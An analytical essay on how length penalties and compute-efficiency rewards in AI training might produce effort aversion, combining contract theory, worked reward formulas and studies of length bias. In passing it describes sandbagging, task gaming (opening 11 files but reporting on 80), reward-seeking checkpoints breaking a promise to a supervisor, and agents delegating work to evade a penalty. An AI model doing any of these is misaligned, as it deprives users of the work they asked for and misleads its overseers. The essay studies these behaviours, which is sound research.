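# Length Penalties, Compute-Efficiency Rewards and Effort Aversion in AI Models

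## Effort, tokens and what an aversion to effort would mean

A length penalty lowers an AI language model's score during training as its output gets longer. It is one kind of compute-efficiency reward, which favours a model for using fewer resources of any kind, including text, calls to outside tools, steps and time. Developers use these rewards because every extra word costs money to produce and keeps the user waiting. A possible side effect is effort aversion, where the model may learn a general disposition to do less work, even when the user wants more.

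The pressure towards short answers began partly as a correction for long ones. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) reports an explanation from Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon. The people who graded models' answers tended to favour long ones, so models learned to write at length, and developers, who had to pay for the extra text, began to reward concision. Singhal argues that if developers reward concision too strongly, models do less than the user asked without saying so. This is one expert's explanation, given to a reporter. Testing it requires a definition of effort for a computer program and a way to distinguish an aversion to effort from the many other reasons a job ends up half done.

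One case will serve throughout. A user tells an AI agent, a language model that can act by opening and editing files, to check each of 80 files for faults. The agent opens 11 and stops. (The numbers come from a real complaint, which Nolan had from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.)

### Principals, agents and the cost of effort

In agency theory, the branch of economics that deals with delegated work, a principal delegates a task to an agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) gives the example of an employer who pays a miner a fixed wage *w*. The miner can work hard, at a personal cost of 10, or shirk at no cost. The employer sees only the gold, which is worth $2,000 if the find is good and $500 if it is poor. The miner gets *w* − 10 from working hard and *w* from shirking, and so shirks. If the cost is in dollars, hard work is worth more than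 it costs when it raises the chance of a good find by more than two thirds of a percentage point, because $10 is two thirds of one percent of the $1,500 difference between the finds.

The general version appears in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the scientific background to that year's economics prize. The agent chooses an amount of effort *a* and bears a cost *c*(*a*). The principal receives *b*(*a*) + ε, where ε is random noise. Both *b* and *c* rise with *a*, so the principal would like more effort and the agent less. Leaving risk aside, a payment *t* gives the agent *t* − *c*(*a*) and the principal *b*(*a*) + ε − *t*. Their combined payoff is highest when *b*(*a*) − *c*(*a*) is largest. A principal who could see *a* would pay for that amount of effort. When *a* is hidden, the principal can pay only for results, and a bad result may be due to noise. Under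 a fixed payment, the agent's best choice is the least effort that still earns the payment.

This account depends on effort becoming more burdensome as it increases. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, describes effort as an input with "direct disutility for the agent", and writes the agent's welfare as *U*(*w*) − *V*(*a*), satisfaction from pay minus a burden that grows with effort. A footnote considers the opposite extreme, in which effort is no burden up to a ceiling and impossible above it. The conflict then disappears, and the agent works at the ceiling. People usually picture a computer in roughly this way, running until the job is done because running is no burden to it. The question about length penalties is whether they give a model something that works like a rising *V*. A deduction for long output resembles a deduction for hard work only under certain conditions.

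Economists and lawyers disagree about whether AI agents fit the theory. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, think they do. They call it "rational laziness" when a student leaves a group project to the others, and they propose modeling an AI agent as having utility that rises with the quality of its work and falls with the computing it uses. They acknowledge that part of their case depends on treating the agent and the company that sells it as one. The distinction matters because the company pays for the computing. It can save money by lowering the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, and a model that then reasons less is only following its setting. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues instead that such agents "lack competence, not motivation", so incentive pay would address the wrong problem. On that view, the agent with 80 files stopped because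 it was not good enough at the job.

### How training puts a price on text

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It writes them one at a time, and each takes some computation, so the number of tokens is the usual measure of a model's effort. Many recent models write reasoning tokens, also called a chain of thought, before their answer, in which they try out steps, check them and start again. For an agent with tools, effort includes more than tokens. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) lists the choice of tool, the number of retries, how much of its stored memory the agent consults and whether it asks the user. The paper then combines these into a single number, because its theory requires only an unseen action that is burdensome to the agent and raises the chance of success. That simplification would lose information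 in the case of the 80 files, because an agent can open all of them without reading any carefully.

A model first learns to predict text, and developers then shape its behaviour by reinforcement learning. In its common form, the model makes several attempts at the same task, a program scores them, and training makes attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. On a mathematics problem, the score can come from checking the answer. Where no such check exists, it comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which they would prefer. If those people favoured long answers, the reward model will score long answers higher, which researchers call length bias.

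To see how a length penalty changes the comparison between attempts, suppose a model tries one problem four times. Each attempt earns 1 point if correct and nothing if wrong, minus 0.2 points per thousand tokens.

| Attempt | Tokens | Score without penalty | Distance from average | Score with penalty | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 400 | 1.00 | +0.50 | 0.92 | +0.55 |
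| Correct, long | 900 | 1.00 | +0.50 | 0.82 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, short | 300 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.06 | −0.43 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.57 |

Correct answers still score much higher than wrong ones, and the short correct answer now does so by a wider margin. But if the problem is so hard that all four attempts fail, their scores differ only because of length, so training reinforces the shortest failure.

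These points exist only during training, and none are deducted later when a user gives the model 80 files. The lasting effect is a change in the model's tendencies, so saying that a trained model has an aversion to effort means that it behaves as if it had one. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* treats patience, another economic trait, in the same way. It describes its agents as behaving as if they discounted the future and makes no claim about what they experience.

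### Four tests for an aversion to effort

Functional effort aversion, in this behavioural sense, is a stable disposition to give up some task success in order to do less work, whether or not the model feels anything. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, set feeling aside in the same way, and define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. Four tests give the idea some content:

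- CHOICE: the model picks less work when nothing else differs.
- TRADE-OFF: it gives up success to save work.
- TRANSFER: it does so on tasks and in settings where no penalty applied.
- CAUSE: the disposition grows with the training penalty, other things equal.

CHOICE can be tested with an existing design. Wang and colleagues offer a model a task with *n* items or the same task with 2*n*, for instance 5 temperature conversions or 10, in random order, and the model must then do the one it picked. The equivalent here would be 40 files or 80. The difficulty is meeting the condition that "nothing else differs". Eighty files bring more chances of a mistake, so a model strongly trained to avoid errors might pick 40 for that reason alone. Eighty files are also more useful to the user, so a model strongly trained to be helpful might pick 80 despite an aversion. Even without these two differences,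 a model could prefer 40 just to save compute, which is the right choice if both options serve the user equally well.

TRADE-OFF requires a loss, so it excludes thrift. If one file in twenty has a fault, the agent missed three or four faults in the 69 files it didn't open. The loss has to be the user's, because stopping at 11 files may have earned the best available training score, and by that measure the model gave up nothing. The size of the loss relative to the tokens saved also matters, so an agent that misses one fault for every million tokens it saves should be distinguished from one that misses a fault for every thousand.

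A shorter answer on a new kind of task does not satisfy TRANSFER. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) describes a small reasoning model whose length training used only mathematics problems with checkable answers. Its responses also became much shorter on general reasoning and open-ended questions, but performance held steady or rose slightly, so the model did not sacrifice quality for brevity. It would count if a model went through length penalties on mathematics and afterwards skipped files that it could have checked. The test setting must also impose no penalty of its own on effort. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game in which an agent can pay a fee to uncover a danger facing another player. When the fee rose from 0.15 to 0.40 points, the share of cases in which the model GPT-5.6 Sol paid it fell from 98.9% to 4.4%. The fee was part of the game's scoring,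 so the result is no evidence of an aversion left over from training.

To test whether a length penalty causes a model to skip files, a researcher would train copies of one model on the same data with no penalty, a small one and a large one, and then count the skipped files. Each level needs several runs, because a single run without a penalty might look exactly like a penalised one. This could have happened in an experiment on sentence structure in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026). In the version without a restraint on how far training could move the model, runs with no length penalty ended anywhere from never to always using the shorter of two equivalent constructions, depending on the random starting point. With any penalty above zero, every run ended up always using the shorter one.

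CAUSE concerns where a disposition came from, and a model could fail this test while meeting the other three. For example, if the program that scored its training tasks had checked only the first few files of each batch, the model could have learned to stop early without any length penalty. It would be averse to effort in the functional sense, but because no length penalty caused the aversion, removing one would not help.

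Aversion to effort is not enough to cause shirking. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in the popular version of its background paper, says incentive problems arise when interests clash and behaviour is hard to observe. For shirking, this means the principal must want more work than the agent wants to do, and must have trouble seeing how much the agent did. If an agent opens 11 of 80 files, a user who wanted a quick sample has no complaint. A user who wanted all 80 does, but can find the shortfall by checking a log of opened files. The economists' problem fits AI agents best when it comes to how carefully they read each file, because that stays hidden even from a user who checks the log.

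### What else could explain the unopened files

Low effort is most easily confused with a brief style, because both produce few tokens. An agent with a brief style still checks all 80 files but writes only one line about each, so counting the files checked, rather than the words written, distinguishes the two. The length penalty in the sentence-structure experiment changed only style. It moved models towards more compact wording, both in the constructions used in training and in some others, and they left no task undone.

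Efficient stopping is harder to separate from an aversion to effort, because the agent does in fact do less. If the user had asked whether *any* of the 80 files contained a certain password, and the eleventh did, stopping there would be correct. Reasoning models can often save effort in this way because they are prone to overthinking, which means using reasoning tokens that do not raise the chance of a correct answer, or that lower it. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that a penalty on needless re-checking and length made models' answers to mathematics problems shorter and, on average, more accurate. A model that writes less and gets more right has given up nothing, so it fails TRADE-OFF. The opposite error, underthinking, means stopping when more work would have raised the chance of success. An aversion to effort would cause underthinking, but so would poor judgement about when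 a job is finished.

Another possible explanation is inability, which *Governing AI Agents* would consider first. The agent may have lost track of its list or mistaken 11 files for the whole folder. One check is to hand over the remaining 69 files one at a time. Failure would show that the agent lacked the skill to process them, but success would leave open whether it could keep track of 80 files at once. Better evidence would come from keeping the job the same and changing only the credit offered. If the agent then finishes all 80, it was able to do so before.

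Some models also wrap up early when a long job nearly fills their context window, the limited amount of text they can take in at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurry to finish as it neared this limit, a habit called "context anxiety". Researchers at the AI company Cognition, according to Fortune (2025), saw the same model cut corners when it thought the window was nearly full, even though plenty of room remained. Condensing the earlier text to free up space did not stop the habit, but starting again in an empty window with notes from the previous session did. A plain aversion to work should have survived this reset, since the model still had just as many files to check. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* adds that the habit was gone when the company ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same set-up, so this behavior is a poor guide to models in general.

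An agent may also do badly on purpose because a poor result serves another goal, such as looking less capable than it is. Researchers call this sandbagging. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen mention it alongside acting "lazy", but the motives differ. An effort-averse agent stops early to save work, whereas a sandbagging agent may work hard to fail, for example by reading all 80 files and leaving out the faults it found. An experimenter could tell them apart by keeping the number of files fixed and changing the consequences of a good result. This should affect sandbagging, while effort aversion should depend on the number of files.

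## Theory: when a length penalty acts like a cost of effort

The agent of economic theory chooses the effort *a* that makes pay minus effort cost, *c*(*a*), as large as possible. If a payment *w* comes only with success, and effort *a* gives a chance *P*(*a*) of success, the agent maximises:

*w* × *P*(*a*) − *c*(*a*)

Training with a length penalty pushes a model towards a similar maximum. Let *n* be the number of reasoning tokens, *p*(*n*) the chance of a correct answer after *n* tokens, and λ the points that the developer deducts for each token. If a correct answer earns one point, the average score is:

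*p*(*n*) − λ*n*

In the second expression, the point for a correct answer replaces the pay, and λ*n* replaces the effort cost. But the first expression describes what an agent cares about, while the second describes which behaviour training will strengthen. This difference may matter, but the first step is to work out what behaviour the second expression favours.

### The length that training favours

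Suppose each token has the same small chance, *k*, of bringing the model to the solution if it has not already got there. The chance of success is then *p*(*n*) = 1 − exp(−*kn*), which climbs quickly at first and then levels off. A hard task has a small *k*, and its solution takes 1/*k* tokens on average. One more token raises the chance of success by *k* exp(−*kn*) and costs λ, so the best length is the one at which the two are equal:

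*k* exp(−*kn*) = λ, which gives *n*\* = ln(*k*/λ)/*k*

At that length the chance of success is 1 − λ/*k*. If *k* is no greater than λ, the penalty for even the first token exceeds its benefit, so the best length is zero.

When λ is 0.0001, the penalty is a tenth of a point per thousand tokens, half that in the earlier example of four attempts. On a fairly easy task with *k* = 0.001, the best length is about 2,300 tokens, with a 90% chance of success. On a harder task with *k* = 0.0002, it is about 3,470 tokens, with a 50% chance. On the hardest task, with *k* = 0.00008, the best length is zero, so the best policy, meaning the pattern of behaviour with the highest average score, does not attempt it.

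It is therefore hard to judge the penalty's effect from response length. As tasks get harder, the best length rises to about 3,680 tokens, at *k* = 0.00027, and then falls. About 1,500 tokens is best both for an easy task with *k* = 0.002, where the model succeeds 95% of the time, and for a hard one with *k* = 0.00012, where it succeeds 17% of the time.

Some evidence supports a curve of this shape. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, fitted the same curve, with a ceiling below 100%, to six small open models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and it explained at least 98% of the variation each time. However, they measured the share of questions that a model had answered correctly within *n* tokens, so part of the levelling-off comes from mixing easy and hard questions. The curve for any single task could look different.

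Their fitted curves also begin late. Two reasoning models got nothing right in mathematics before about 1,000 tokens. A warm-up of that length would add a tenth of a point to the penalty for attempting any task, and the best policy would then be to skip every task with *k* below about 0.00017. As *k* fell past that threshold, output would drop suddenly from about 4,100 tokens, with a 41% chance of success, to none.

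The calculation also assumes that the model cannot tell whether it has already succeeded. If it could, it would stop once it succeeded, and until then each further token would be worth *k* − λ, no matter how many it had already written. The best policy would be to continue until success if *k* were greater than λ, and otherwise never to start. So when a model can check its own answer, a length penalty gives it no reason to start a task and then give up.

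The same is true of the 80 files. Suppose each file takes 1,000 tokens to read, for a length penalty of 0.1 points, and one in twenty has a fault. If training gives one point per fault found, reading a file earns 0.05 points on average, which is less than the penalty, so the best policy opens none. At three points per fault, the average rises to 0.15 and the best policy opens all 80. Stopping at 11 is the best policy only if the credit per file shrinks as the work goes on. This could happen if a grader sees only the final report and finds 11 careful entries nearly as convincing as 80.

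### Charging only for correct answers

A developer can avoid rewarding abandonment by deducting for length only when the answer is correct. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give a common version, in which a correct answer earns 1 − λ*n* and a wrong one earns zero. The average score becomes:

*p*(*n*) × (1 − λ*n*)

A model that writes nothing scores zero. Its first token raises the average score by *k*, and there is not yet any success for the deduction to reduce. Since *k* is positive for any task that the model can solve at all, writing something always beats writing nothing. The best length now satisfies exp(*kn*) + *kn* = 1 + *k*/λ, which gives these results for λ = 0.0001:

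| Task | Charge on every attempt: tokens | Success | Charge on correct answers only: tokens | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.001 | 2,300 | 90% | 2,180 | 89% |
| *k* = 0.0002 | 3,470 | 50% | 3,960 | 55% |
| *k* = 0.00008 | 0 | 0% | 4,530 | 30% |

The hardest task now gets the most tokens. When all four attempts at a problem fail, they now all score zero, so training no longer reinforces the shortest failure.

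It does not stop the model from accepting a lower success rate in exchange for shorter answers. The length that maximizes reward stays below 5,000 tokens however hard the task is, although the hardest task in the table takes 12,500 tokens on average to solve. A correct answer longer than 10,000 tokens would score below zero, and so below a wrong answer. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that a fixed length penalty can outweigh the reward for long, correct reasoning on hard problems, so they reduce the penalty when few of the model's attempts succeed.

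If wrong answers carry no length penalty, a model that is going to fail anyway has no reason to stop. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a penalty that is smaller on hard problems but still applies to wrong answers, and that applies in full to any attempt that reaches the length limit. This is meant to keep the model from using up its whole budget. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) sets the length term to zero for wrong answers, but gives a response that exceeds the limit a score of −1.

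Guessing is a more serious problem. The curve so far assumes that a model that writes nothing is never right, which is reasonable for a mathematics problem with a numerical answer. But if 19 files in 20 have no fault, a model that answers "no fault" without reading is right 95% of the time. Reading can then improve only the remaining 5%, while the deduction also applies to the 95% that were already correct. If the deduction applies only to correct answers, the best policy is to read a file only when *k* is above 0.0019, which means reaching the right verdict within about 530 tokens on average. If it applies to every attempt, the threshold is 0.002, so the change makes almost no difference here.

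*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a real system that came close to this kind of guessing, a model that predicts users' search queries. A fixed penalty per token pushed it towards answering directly, with little visible reasoning. Some short answers were good because the user's intent was obvious, but others could be popular queries guessed without using the input. As the penalty continued, the model lost its reasoning before it had learned to base its queries on the input. The developers concluded that a length penalty needs a separate check on quality.

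### When the saving harms the user

Whether a shorter answer is a loss depends on what a correct answer is worth. Suppose tokens cost $10 per million, or a thousandth of a cent each. A developer who awards one point for a correct answer and deducts 0.0001 points per token is valuing a correct answer at 10 cents.

A user who values the answer at 10 cents and pays for the tokens would choose the lengths that are best under the penalty. For a user who values it at $100, the right λ is a thousand times smaller. On the task that the best policy abandons under the original penalty, the same formula then gives about 83,600 tokens, which would cost 84 cents and raise the chance of success to 99.9%. Even a user who valued the answer at 13 cents would want the model to try that task.

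The loss is less visible on easy tasks, but still large compared with the saving. With *k* = 0.001, the $100 user would want the model to use about 9,200 tokens, but under the penalty it uses about 2,300. This saves 7 cents but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which costs the user about $10 on average.

Waiting time also matters. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, 83,600 tokens take about 14 minutes. For a user whose time is worth $1 a minute, that wait costs far more than the tokens. This user would want fewer tokens, but still about 47,700, which take eight minutes.

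Spending fewer tokens on one user's task can harm that user but help others. When a developer has a fixed amount of computing to share out, 83,600 tokens can go to one hard task or to 36 of the easy ones, which would yield about 33 correct answers at the lengths that the penalty favours. If every answer is worth the same, the developer should abandon the hard task, and λ is the value of the tokens in their best other use. But the same λ applies to every user during training, whether they have an idle question or are checking 80 files before a product launch. Unless the model also learns to respond to an effort setting or to what the user says is at stake, the second user has no way to get more work from it.

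### Whose cost is it?

The model doesn't pay for these tokens. Under a subscription, the developer pays, and the user wants every token that improves the answer enough to justify the wait. At the assumed price, 24 tasks of 83,600 tokens each would use up a $20 monthly subscription. If users pay by the token, the conflict reverses, because the developer earns more from a longer answer. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen say that payment by the token encourages wordiness and that subscriptions encourage lower quality.

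These are ordinary conflicts between a company and its customers, and they can arise even if the model has no disposition to save effort. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggest that a company may build its own trade-off into an agent by design, or that the agent may "internalize" the company's goals through training. A length penalty might bring about the second, but they offer that possibility as a plausible assumption and do not work out how it would happen.

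Two formal models from 2026 treat contracts for AI work in more detail. In Sreenivas and Larson's model, the agent chooses a language model and a number of tokens, and the user sees only the quality of the result. The user promises the agent a share α of the result's value, and the agent pays for its own tokens. The formula for *n*\* above also gives the agent's best number of tokens if the agent's reward per correct answer replaces the one point and the price of a token replaces λ. If α is below a certain threshold, the agent writes nothing.

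In their solution, the user's best contract for the abandoned task pays the agent $3.54 for a correct answer, which the user values at $100. The agent would then write about 41,800 tokens and succeed 96% of the time. A single party that both paid for the work and received the full benefit would choose 83,600 tokens, twice as many. The user doesn't promise more because a larger payment would cost more than the extra success is worth.

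Sreenivas and Larson assume that the effort cost is a known price per token, which makes sense for a company that buys access to public models and sells the results. They also tested the theory with a simple learning program that chose between pairs of models and token budgets, and received a score for accuracy minus a charge for tokens. It learned to switch from the cheaper model to the better one at shares typically within 10 to 15% of those the theory predicts. This is some evidence that a learner limits token use while its score includes a charge for tokens. However, the program chose budgets for language models, and the experiment did not examine whether those models had any effort cost of their own.

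*Incentive-Responsive Agents* models an assistant that works for the same user for months. It gives the agent a hidden effort *e* between 0 and 1, at a cost of ½*c*ₑ*e*², and sets *c*ₑ to 1 in its simulation. Each extra unit of effort therefore costs more than the one before. A rising cost could explain why an agent stops after 11 of 80 equally useful files, which a fixed penalty per token could not. But this paper, too, assumes the cost rather than deriving it from training. Simulated agents with no bonus and no future at stake made almost no effort, and those under the full incentive scheme averaged 0.56. The low effort follows from the assumed cost, so it does not show that real agents shirk.

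The paper's main theorem depends on the same assumption. It gives the minimum weight an agent must put on its future for high effort to be worthwhile, and this minimum rises with the extra cost of high effort. If high effort has no extra cost, the minimum is zero, and any agent would work hard even without a long relationship or a threat of replacement.

The remedy for using too few tokens also depends on the cause. A company that limits tokens to save money will use more if the user pays enough for success. A model that learned during training to stop early will not necessarily respond to payment, since none of the user's money reaches it. To know which remedy applies, we need to explain how a penalty in training could make the trained model averse to effort, and neither contract model includes that explanation.

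### From a penalty to a disposition

Such an account holds only if training rewards the model for giving up success, the model learns something more general than a few habits, and what it learns outlasts the penalty and isn't canceled by anything else in training.

On the curve above, more tokens always help, so a length penalty always rewards some loss of success. Real models overthink, so their success rate can fall as they write more. Suppose a model's accuracy peaks at 4,000 tokens and it normally writes 10,000. A light penalty could remove 6,000 tokens and make the model more accurate. Shortening the output starts to reduce accuracy only below 4,000 tokens. Whether training goes that far depends on the size of the penalty and how many unnecessary tokens the model wrote to begin with.

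Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, raises a well-known objection to the premise about generality, arguing that reward changes a system's behaviour without becoming the system's goal. In the usual forms of reinforcement learning, reward determines how strongly an update reinforces whatever computation led to an action. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin will probably learn to put rubbish in bins, but it has no particular reason to care about the reward. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward.

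By the same reasoning, a length penalty might teach a model habits, such as checking its answer once rather than three times or starting its final answer as soon as it has a result, without making it want to save tokens. This is a good objection to the claim that the model dislikes work. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the model has functional effort aversion, which concerns behaviour and so could consist of a collection of habits. But it makes TRANSFER harder to meet, because a habit of checking an equation only once is little evidence of what a model will do with a folder of files.

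*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, explains why habits might become more general. It says that training strengthens any pattern inside a model that causes well-scored behaviour. In a discussion below the essay, its author agrees that a length penalty selects for patterns in this way. Many patterns could produce the same short answers and so get the same score, including good judgement about when to stop, a brief style and a general tendency to do less. But narrow habits work badly on unfamiliar tasks, so the essay predicts that varied training will favour patterns that apply widely. If so, a penalty on hundreds of kinds of task should be more likely to create a general aversion than a penalty on mathematics alone. The essay also warns that current models stay close to what they learned from predicting text,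 which would limit the effect.

A model might also pursue reward directly, contrary to Turner's expectation. Language models have read about training and reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader, the program that scores the model, rewards. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Late in the run, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks broke the promise 87% of the time, against 9% for the copy that had learned that it rewards honesty. Earlier in the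 run, the figures were 40% and 24%.

So reward can come to influence a model's choices through its beliefs about the grader, and this influence grew during training. The copy from late in training that had learned that the grader rewards honesty usually left the task unfinished, which comes close to Turner's case of taking the reward without the finished task. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the researchers count a model as reward-seeking even if it follows the grader for some further purpose, and they suspect that documents about honesty made the models more honest whatever the grader was said to reward. The finding also suggests another way a length penalty could work. A reward-seeking model would write less when it believed the grader penalizes length, and more when it believed the grader doesn't. The experiments concerned promises and coding style, but a version with length as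 the disputed preference would test this directly.

The next premise is that the disposition outlasts the penalty, which ends with training. An agent that worked out its best action afresh each time would notice that the penalty had gone and use as many tokens as helped. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proves that an agent that chooses its best action can change its behaviour only if its options, payoffs or beliefs change. A model that runs on habit would carry on as before. A reward-seeker might also keep saving tokens, since according to the essay on behavioural selection, such a model may act as if it could still be in training. The absence of a penalty in deployment is therefore a problem only for the view that the model correctly works out its best action each time.

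The last premise is that no other part of training cancels the effect. Without a length penalty, the average score on a checkable task is *p*(*n*), which rises with every token, so the best policy never stops. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on why models cheat in training, describes how never stopping could become a lasting disposition. Many training tasks have no user to return to. A model that says it is stuck earns nothing, while one that keeps trying sometimes succeeds, so the model may learn never to stop. Developers can add tasks that reward an admission of failure, such as a request to repair a file that does not exist. But if they leave out tasks that prove impossible only after millions of tokens, the model may learn to admit failure on short jobs and never on long ones. The essay presents these ideas as speculative and has no direct evidence of how companies build their training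 tasks.

This pressure and a length penalty might cancel out, but they could also combine to encourage task gaming, which means making a task look complete without completing it. Suppose the task with *k* = 0.0002 has a 500-token shortcut that the checking program wrongly accepts 90% of the time. Without a penalty, honest work scores higher than the shortcut once it exceeds about 11,500 tokens. With λ = 0.0001, honest work can average at most 0.15 points, while the shortcut averages 0.85. If admitting failure earns nothing, task gaming is then the best policy. In the file example, the agent would open 11 files and report on 80. A user might call that laziness, though a strong drive to finish would be part of the cause.

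### Would trained laziness last?

Some people hope for lazy AI, because a system unwilling to make the effort to seize power would be safer than one that pursued its goals without limit. Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, respond in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their book. They accept that training could produce a language model that talks and acts like a lazy person, and that some of the laziness might be real. But they predict that it would be a "surface patch" that would wear away as developers pushed the system towards harder problems, such as curing cancer.

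Their main reason is that planning to be lazy takes a more complicated structure than planning that simply pushes towards a goal. A lazy system has to push a little but not too much, avoid building anything that pushes harder, and avoid trying too hard to get the amount exactly right. They think training is unlikely to find this structure, or to keep it in place as a system becomes more capable and begins to change itself. Their evidence is a general lesson they draw from past research on the problem, and the essay reports no experiment. Anyone who doubts that planning has one simple underlying form will find the prediction much less convincing.

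They also say that companies would not pay to train AI to give up, because persistent agents are more profitable. Length penalties partly undercut this point. Companies have a commercial reason to discourage long work, since computing costs money, and they may create some laziness unintentionally. But the same companies want agents that finish long jobs, and customers who find 69 files unopened will complain. Commercial pressure therefore probably works against the kinds of laziness that customers can see.

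The prediction is about systems far more capable than people and has little bearing on whether a present-day assistant shirks. Even if heavy training for scientific research would remove a shallow habit of shirking, that habit could still lead an assistant to leave files unread today.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that a very lazy person who could create a hard-working servant would do so, and would then never have to work again. This part of their argument applies sooner, because some AI agents can already hand work to other models. If a length penalty counts only the tokens that an agent writes itself, the agent can best reduce its penalty for checking 80 files by giving them to helpers. The helpers' tokens don't count toward the penalty, but someone still pays for the computing. The user might get a complete check from an agent that had learned to avoid work, at a higher total cost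 than if the agent had read the files itself.

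## Training experiments with human feedback: the bias towards long answers and its correction

The formulas above start from a score that ignores length. A reward model with length bias adds points for longer answers before the developer applies any penalty. A length penalty may only offset some or all of this bonus, or it may be large enough that extra length lowers the total score. It could act like an effort cost only in the second case.

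### How a mild preference grows

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that people who compare two answers may unconsciously take the longer one to be better or more complete. The tendency is mild in the three datasets that Singhal, Xu and colleagues studied in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). A rule that always picks the longer answer would agree with the labels 56% of the time for human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, 60% for votes on answers to technical questions, and 63% for pairs of chatbot replies that a language model had written to be more and less helpful. A coin toss would agree 50% of the time.

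Reward models trained on these comparisons depended much more on length. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 for the open-ended questions, 0.55 for the technical ones and 0.67 for the chatbot replies. The reward models learned little from most pairs. When they scored one answer far above the other, it was usually the longer one, even where people had preferred the shorter. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned to rely on length from a small number of easy pairs in which the longer answer was also the better one.

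Training then enlarges the bias, because the model begins to write answers unlike any that people compared. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained models on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Preferred answers in their data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in summaries. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long.

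This method still has an implicit reward, which depends on how much more likely training has made an answer. This reward had little or no relation to length on the original comparisons, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variation on the models' own new answers, so a check on the original data would have missed most of the problem.

### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. They grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. Gains within a band would reflect better content, and the rest would come from answers moving into longer bands. Length accounted for 98% of the gain on the open-ended questions, where answers grew from 100 tokens to 230. It accounted for about 73% on the chatbot replies and 47% on the technical questions,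 where answers were already close to the maximum length.

The 98% figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell in the same length bands. In a second run, with a stronger constraint on how far the model could move from its starting point, the gain was smaller, and length still accounted for 85% of it.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

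reward = 1 − |*n*/*L* − 1|

Here *n* is the answer's length and *L* is a target, such as 156 tokens for the open-ended questions. A panel of language models, used in place of human judges, preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers produced by training with the real reward model. On the chatbot replies, the figures were 64% and 63%.

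The panel may have favoured longer answers, but that cannot fully explain the result. On the open-ended questions, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced longer text than training on the formula did, but won only 48% of comparisons. Training on the formula also did worse without the usual restraint. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the restraint discouraged repetitive padding, so the model could lengthen its answers only by describing more. If so, rewarding length added some content as well as words.

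These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The study is relevant because it shows what developers were correcting when they began to reward concision.

### Cancelling a bonus and adding a charge

Suppose a user asks what is wrong with one of the 80 files. A model writes two correct, equally useful answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 300. A third answer, also 300 tokens long, is better because it explains how to repair the fault. The reward model adds 0.1 points for every hundred tokens. The corrected reward deducts those points, and the over-corrected reward deducts twice as many.

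| Answer | Quality | Biased reward | Corrected reward | Over-corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Long, equally good | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Long, better | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.15 | 0.85 |

Under the biased reward, the long answer could lose almost 0.2 points of quality and still score higher than the short one. The corrected reward scores the two equal answers the same and favors a longer answer whenever the extra tokens improve it at all. Under the over-corrected reward, the short answer scores higher than the better, longer one, so training produces shorter but worse answers.

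If *q* is quality, *b* the bonus per token and λ the deduction, the reward is:

*q* + (*b* − λ)*n*

The calculations in the previous section assumed that *b* was zero, so any positive λ was a net penalty. With human feedback, the economists' conflict over effort begins only when λ exceeds *b*. A developer who knew *b* could cancel it exactly by setting λ equal to *b*. But *b* varies between prompts and changes as the model changes, so a fixed deduction is likely to be too large for some prompts or stages of training and too small for others.

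### Correcting the reward

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the bonus for length before training the language model. Their reward model produces two scores from the same internal representation of an answer, and the sum of the scores is trained to predict which answer people preferred. Additional training terms push one score to follow length and the other to be unrelated to it. They then discard the length score and train the language model on the quality score alone.

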